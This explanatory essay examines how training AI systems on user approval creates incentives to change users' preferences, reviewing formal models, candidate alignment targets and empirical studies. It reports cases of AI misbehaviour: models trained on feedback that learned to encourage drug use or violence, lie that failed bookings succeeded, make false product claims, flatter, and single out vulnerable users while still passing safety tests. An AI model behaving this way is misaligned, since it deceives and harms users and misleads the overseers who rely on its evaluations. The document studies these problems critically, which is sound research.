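Researchers running an exposure trial of companions would have to measure people's enjoyment separately from their desire to continue. They would also need to take more care than when lending someone a kitchen machine, because participants could become attached to something that does them no good. Kirk and colleagues let participants stop a conversation and report harm at any time, and gave them advice about relationships with AI when the trial ended.

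## Choosing an aim for AI systems that change their users

Assuming that preferences stay fixed can do more harm in training an AI system than in forecasting, where it produces a bad prediction that rarely changes what anyone wants. Developers train many AI systems to win their users' approval, and a system that can change what users approve of can score well without serving them better. Developers therefore have to choose an alignment target, the standard they train or design the system to satisfy, knowing that the system may alter the preferences they use to evaluate it.

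### How training on approval works

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a very large collection of writing. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to adjust it towards answers that people like. People pick the better answer in each pair they are shown, and the developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those picks. The language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

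Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that human feedback still plays a central part in training, although developers now also train on examples generated from written principles. Most of this feedback has come from paid annotators, but developers are increasingly interested in using ordinary users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which cost nothing to collect and allow more personalization.

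The fixed-preference assumption enters with the reward model, which is a single scoring rule. The people who supplied the ratings may have changed their minds since, but the reward model still gives the same answer the same score. Training an AI system against it amounts to a forecast that people will still approve of the same things after living with the system. Collecting new ratings every month doesn't solve the problem, because by then the system has already influenced the people who give them.

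### Ten days of company

Suppose an assistant can spend each day either helping a user with her work or keeping her company. At first she values a day of help at 6 and a day of company at 4. After one day of company, she permanently values help at 3 and company at 9. The table gives the ten-day totals.

| Judged by | Ten days of company | Ten days of plain help |
|---|---|---|
| The preferences she holds each day | 4 + (9 × 9) = 85 | 60 |
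| Her initial preferences | 10 × 4 = 40 | 60 |
| Her final preferences | 10 × 9 = 90 | 60 |

Plain help scores 60 each time because it changes nothing. If the developers reward the assistant for her approval each day, the assistant earns 25 points more by changing her than by giving her what she wanted at the start. This extra reward is the influence incentive. For it to take effect, training only has to make behaviour that scored well more common. Nobody has to intend to change her, and the assistant doesn't need a plan.

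An assistant rewarded for a single day's approval would give plain help, because plain help earns 6 that day and offering company earns 4. Over $n$ days, plain help earns $6n$ and company earns $9n - 5$, so company is ahead after two days, by 13 to 12.

The totals of 85 and 90 treat the numbers of two different selves as comparable, but nothing in her choices shows that they are. Once she has changed, she would make the same choices if she valued help at 1 and company at 3. Company would then score only 31 by the preferences she holds each day, and plain help would win. Company comes out ahead only if a point for the changed user is worth at least about 0.7 of a point for the original one. Comparing the options by her initial preferences avoids this problem because it uses only one self's numbers. Training on ratings adds up the stars or thumbs-up clicks of both selves as though they meant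 the same thing, without anyone having considered whether they do.

### A formal model of changing preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a general model of such cases. Researchers usually describe an AI system's decisions with a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change as well. Their version is

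$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle.$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states of the world and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. $\Theta$ is the set of "cognitive states" the person could be in, which include beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. $R_\theta$ is the score that someone in cognitive state $\theta$ gives to what happens. The rule $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probability of each next state of the world and each next cognitive state. In the ten-day example, $\Theta$ has two members, and a day of company moves the user from one to the other.

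Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. The ten-day example is ambiguous because the original user would want plain help every day and the changed user would want company every day. Even a developer who knew exactly what both sets of preferences were and how one turns into the other would not know what the assistant should do.

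In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can either show a man called Bob a conspiracy theory or do nothing. Bob scores the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, the total is zero after two showings and positive from the third. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences and a permanent change from one to the other. A system that maximizes approval as the person gives it will cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and the person's average approval can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it.

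Some researchers have recommended that developers reward AI systems only for immediate results, while others have recommended longer planning. Carroll and colleagues explain why both can be right. A short horizon rules out slow forms of influence and gives a system too little time to benefit from faster ones, but it also leaves out the later harms of influence. For example, a misleading headline wins a click today and makes the reader trust the site less tomorrow. A recommender system that plans only one step ahead will show the headline, while one with a longer horizon will avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

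### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives a developer could choose. The table applies each to the ten-day example, assuming the user's preferences would have stayed the same if the assistant had never kept her company.

| Objective | What the system maximizes | Choice in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Approval by the preferences held at each moment | Company | Rewards influence |
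| Final reward | Approval of the whole period by the preferences held at the end | Company | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Approval by the preferences held at the start | Plain help | Can lock people in, and can still push them to change |
| Natural shifts reward | Approval by the preferences the person would have had without the system | Plain help | Gives up on helping people improve on those preferences |
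| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time approval, using only actions that leave preferences to develop as they would have anyway | Plain help | Often leaves the system nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | Approval of the next step only | Plain help | Permits misleading headlines, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Approval by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose the set |
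| ParetoUD | Outcomes at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences | Depends on what counts as inaction | Inaction may be the only thing allowed |

A system that considers only people's initial preferences can still push them to change. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. A system that serves his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him at it, even though he now rates every day at −10. The natural shifts objective fails in the same example, and using a privileged set of preferences can fail too.

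Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, sets two conditions. A policy must be at least as good as inaction when evaluated from every cognitive state the person could reach, and no other policy that meets this condition may be better for one of those states without being worse for another. In the ten-day example, the result depends on what the user would have had otherwise. If inaction means plain help, each day of company makes her initial self 2 points worse off, so the rule forbids company altogether. If inaction means having no assistant, which both selves value at zero, ten days of company and ten days of help both pass, and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them.

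Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods already resemble some of these objectives, although the match relies on simplifications. Recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to real-time reward. RLHF resembles final reward because people judge an answer after it may have persuaded them, which a model can exploit through flattery or concealment.

Later work has mostly tried to determine which influence is acceptable. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, treat alignment as the task of governing how preferences develop, and object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. Their claim that inaction always satisfies the rule is too strong, because inaction fails the second part of the test whenever another policy is better for one self and no worse for any other. But Carroll and colleagues accept their main point, that the rule may be too cautious to use.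 *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a population, and examines how the strength of alignment interacts with social networks and with differences between people.

### Which preferences should count

Serving a user's **initial preferences** respects her consent, because she had them when she signed up, before the system could influence her. But holding people to their first preferences can trap them. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Charlie begins using a therapy chatbot while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and the chatbot keeps encouraging them because he once approved. Another user, Alice, asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. When she later asks for fast food and tells the assistant to forget the earlier instruction, a system that serves her initial preferences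 has to refuse, however good her reasons are.

Aiming to satisfy Alice's **current preferences** lets her change her mind and has each day judged by the person who lives through it. An adult's present wishes usually deserve that respect. But this aim also leaves the AI system with the full incentive to influence her. An assistant trained to maximize Alice's satisfaction over time could learn to soothe her worries about her health instead of encouraging her to eat well, because soothing pleases her more.

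**Later preferences** are informed by experience, so forecasters should use them. A developer also has to ask whether people should come to want the product, and later preferences cannot settle that when the system produced them. If developers judged assistants by later preferences, the best assistant could be the one that changes its users most thoroughly, so long as they end up satisfied.

**Reflectively endorsed preferences** are those a person would stand by after learning more and thinking it over. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, consider aiming for these preferences a partial solution. It works when people change because they learn something, since their later preferences are better informed. It doesn't settle which preferences to follow when someone drifts into new values or chooses a new way of life, because neither set is more rational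 than the other. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly distinguishes legitimate changes in people's moral judgments, which a developer should follow, from changes a developer might ignore. Telling them apart requires knowing what caused the change.

Kanwal and Tran use endorsement as a limit on the system. A policy is acceptable only if the person, looking back at the end, would not much prefer some readily available alternative. The policy for the ten-day user passes easily, since by then she thinks company was the best choice on every day. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other limits, for example that the system may shift preferences only so far and must not increase the factual errors on which preferences rest.

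**Norms** offer a standard outside the user's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a general-purpose assistant should live up to an ideal of a good assistant, which society would have to work out and agree on. They suggest that a good assistant does not assume it knows what someone wants, and that it helps inform people's hard choices but leaves the decision to them. It lets people's values change through exploration and reflection, without manipulating them. They point out that much RLHF already works this way, because annotators judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they personally enjoy it.

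The advantage of a norm is that changing the user does not raise the assistant's score. If independent judges ask whether the assistant gave good assistance on day one and again on day ten, the user's new taste for company does not automatically count in its favor. But someone has to write the norm, and "without manipulating them" leaves the hardest question to whoever defines manipulation. Ruan would judge AI by whether it adds to people's lasting capability to flourish, and faces the same difficulty in deciding what flourishing includes.

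The choice should depend on how much a system can change its users. Current preferences are a good target for a tool that books flights, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept preference-based training for such narrow tasks. A companion that someone talks to every day for years needs a standard that its own influence cannot easily change. Of the five candidates, only norms come close to providing one.

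### Teachers, friends and paternalism

Teachers and friends change what people want too, and few people object. Kanwal and Tran regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, and Carroll and colleagues note that changing people may be the main point of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot.

The numbers in the ten-day example could also describe a music lesson. A pupil values a day of pop songs at 6 and a day of Bach at 4, and after one day of Bach she values them at 3 and 9. Most people would approve of the teacher's influence. Carroll and colleagues likewise observe that a different story with identical mathematics can make the influence on Bob look desirable. So one cannot tell from the numbers alone whether an influence is legitimate.

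The teacher is acceptable largely because of how she changes her pupil's taste. The pupil knows that the lessons are meant to change it, can ask why Bach is worth the effort, and hears other opinions from her friends. An AI tutor could meet all of these conditions. Training on approval creates a further difference, because the system produces many ways of talking to people and training reinforces those that raise the ratings, whether they work by giving reasons or by exploiting loneliness. A teacher may also want to be liked, but her manner was not selected over millions of trials for its effect on her ratings.

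The other common objection is that any target except current preferences is paternalistic. If the user now wants company and the developers withhold it because her earlier self would have disapproved, they are overruling an adult about her own life. Kanwal and Tran allow for intervention where existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, which is further than many people would go. Sharma and colleagues, who worry about AI's influence, give the objection some support. They hold that people have to discover their own values, so an AI that substitutes its judgment for a user's risks disempowering her, even if the aim is to help her.

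The charge is strong against a developer who refuses a user's request, but weak against one who declines to create that request in the first place. Nearly any reasonable norm would let an assistant provide company to someone who asks for it. Preventing a developer from training the assistant to steer her towards company in order to raise her approval doesn't overrule anyone. Alice's case is harder because she has made conflicting requests, and the assistant has to disregard one to honour the other.

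### Evidence that approval rewards influence

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested approval training on a small language model that its developers had trained to be safe. They had the model talk to simulated users and repeatedly retrained it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted that encouragement. It also learned to respond to a failed booking by saying that the booking had succeeded, or by asking whether the user really wanted to make the trip.

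In another version, only 2 percent of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful answers. The model learned to recognize these users from hints about their character and behaved well with nearly everyone else. Adding safety examples to training did little to reduce harmful behaviour, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using other AI models to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

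Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows what happens if some users do this but doesn't measure how many real users do. Also, much of what the model learned was deception or flattery, and a user who believes a false claim about her booking still has the same preferences as before.

Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases of the most common kind, the distortion of beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Some people who sent personal messages written by the AI later regretted it, saying things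 like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues also found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher.

These findings are to be expected if the influence incentive is at work, but they do not prove that it is. People choose which conversations to rate, and someone may give a thumbs-up because she was glad to hand over a decision. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next.

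Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, provide the best evidence on the other side. They gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30 that included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and judging a public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked to one of two chatbots for two and a half to four minutes. One chatbot behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT, and the other had instructions to make people feel confident in their leaning.

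The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63 percent more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Even so, talking to it brought people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent had expected the gap to widen. The more sycophantic chatbot neither narrowed nor widened the gap.

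Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly lower, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 points for enjoyment, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models and found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024. If approval rewarded ever more flattery, participants should have preferred the more sycophantic chatbot, and sycophancy should have increased over time.

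This is good news about sycophancy, but it leaves the influence incentive largely untested, because each conversation lasted a few minutes and the whole session typically took an hour. A similarly short experiment with the ten-day user would find that she liked plain help more than company, as she does on the first day, but the incentive comes from what she will approve of later. The participants may also have disliked the extra flattery only because ordinary chatbots already supply as much as people want.

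An average can also hide a minority worth targeting. Suppose flattery lowers the ratings of 98 users by 0.1 points each and raises those of 2 users by 2 points each. Flattering everyone changes the total by

$$(98 \times -0.1) + (2 \times 2) = -5.8,$$

while flattering only the two who like it raises the total by 4. A system that treats all users alike would learn not to flatter. One that can tell them apart, as the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment could, would learn to flatter the two.

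There is evidence that users' approval can reward an AI system for behaving harmfully towards some people, particularly in personal conversations. In theory, a system could also change its users' preferences because the change raises its ratings, but no study has yet shown a deployed system doing this.

### Delayed ratings

Developers could ask people to rate an answer after they have seen its consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (*RLHS*, 2025) tested this idea with shopping chatbots. They trained one on ratings given right after the conversation and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome, such as finding out whether a television had the required resolution. AI models stood in for the shoppers during training. Then 200 real people tried the chatbots and rated them from 1 to 5.

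| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings barely distinguish the two chatbots, although one of them had learned to make false claims about the products. Delaying the ratings clearly helps against deception, but the researchers told each shopper what to look for, so nobody's wants could change during the study. When preferences do change, delay does not help and can make matters worse. The ten-day user rates company 4 on the first day and 9 on the last, so waiting for her rating would increase the reward for changing her. Developers who delay ratings should therefore also record what users wanted at the start.

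### Exposure trials before release

An exposure trial can reveal changes that ratings from a single conversation miss. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues found that early ratings overstate the lasting appeal of a warm AI. It also showed that such trials are feasible, since 89 percent of participants finished. A shorter trial would have missed part of the difference in reliance between people who discussed emotional topics with the AI and those who discussed politics. The first group relied on the AI more, by 7 points on a 100-point scale in the first week and by 10 in the fourth.

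To judge a change as well as detect it, developers would have to ask participants beforehand whether they would welcome it. If most people say at the start that they would not want to become more dependent on an AI for company, but a month later they are more dependent and content with that, their contentment should not count as a success. Developers should also decide in advance what result would stop the release. A four-week trial is long for a company that releases several models a year, so it may have to reserve full trials for models that behave very differently from the last one.

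### Measures of preference shift

Kanwal and Tran propose a budget for influence. Let $\Delta_t$ be the distance between a user's expected preferences at time $t$ with the system and with some baseline, such as a human tutor or no system at all. The developer then sets two limits:

$$\sum_t \Delta_t \le B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max} \text{ at every } t.$$

In the ten-day example, the value of help falls by 3 and the value of company rises by 5. Adding these gives a distance of 8 on each of the last nine days, or 72 in total. A daily limit below 8 would forbid company entirely. A total budget of 40 with no daily limit would allow it from the fifth day, since only five changed days would follow. The example doesn't show which limit is right, and the budget would restrict the music teacher just as much. Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to slow change down, but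 as written it caps the size of the gap, however gradually it opens.

No developer is known to have trained a system under such a budget, and Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure the distance, which baseline to use and where to set the limits. But it is already possible to measure the shift. The 28-day ChatGPT trial, for example, measured how personal conversations changed people's willingness to confide in an AI. If such a measurement showed a change, a developer could investigate the cause before deciding whether the change was bad.

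### User control

Letting users set limits answers much of the charge of paternalism. The best evidence that users would do so is the experiment on phone use, in which an optional time-limit tool reduced screen time. An AI companion could offer similar limits on time or warmth. Alice's case suggests that it could also ask users, when they set a limit, whether they want to be able to lift it at once or only after a day's wait.

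Letting users turn off an AI companion's memory would probably do little to make the companion less appealing, though the option may be worth having for privacy. Kirk and colleagues randomly varied whether the AI could remember earlier conversations, and this had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that settings also give a system something new to influence, because an assistant that earns more reward in some modes than in others has an incentive to talk its user into those modes. They suggest designing systems that rank outcomes only within a given sequence of user settings and have no preference between sequences. Such an assistant would try to be good company when the user asked for company and helpful when she asked for help, but it would gain nothing from her choice. It is still unclear how to build this into a large model.
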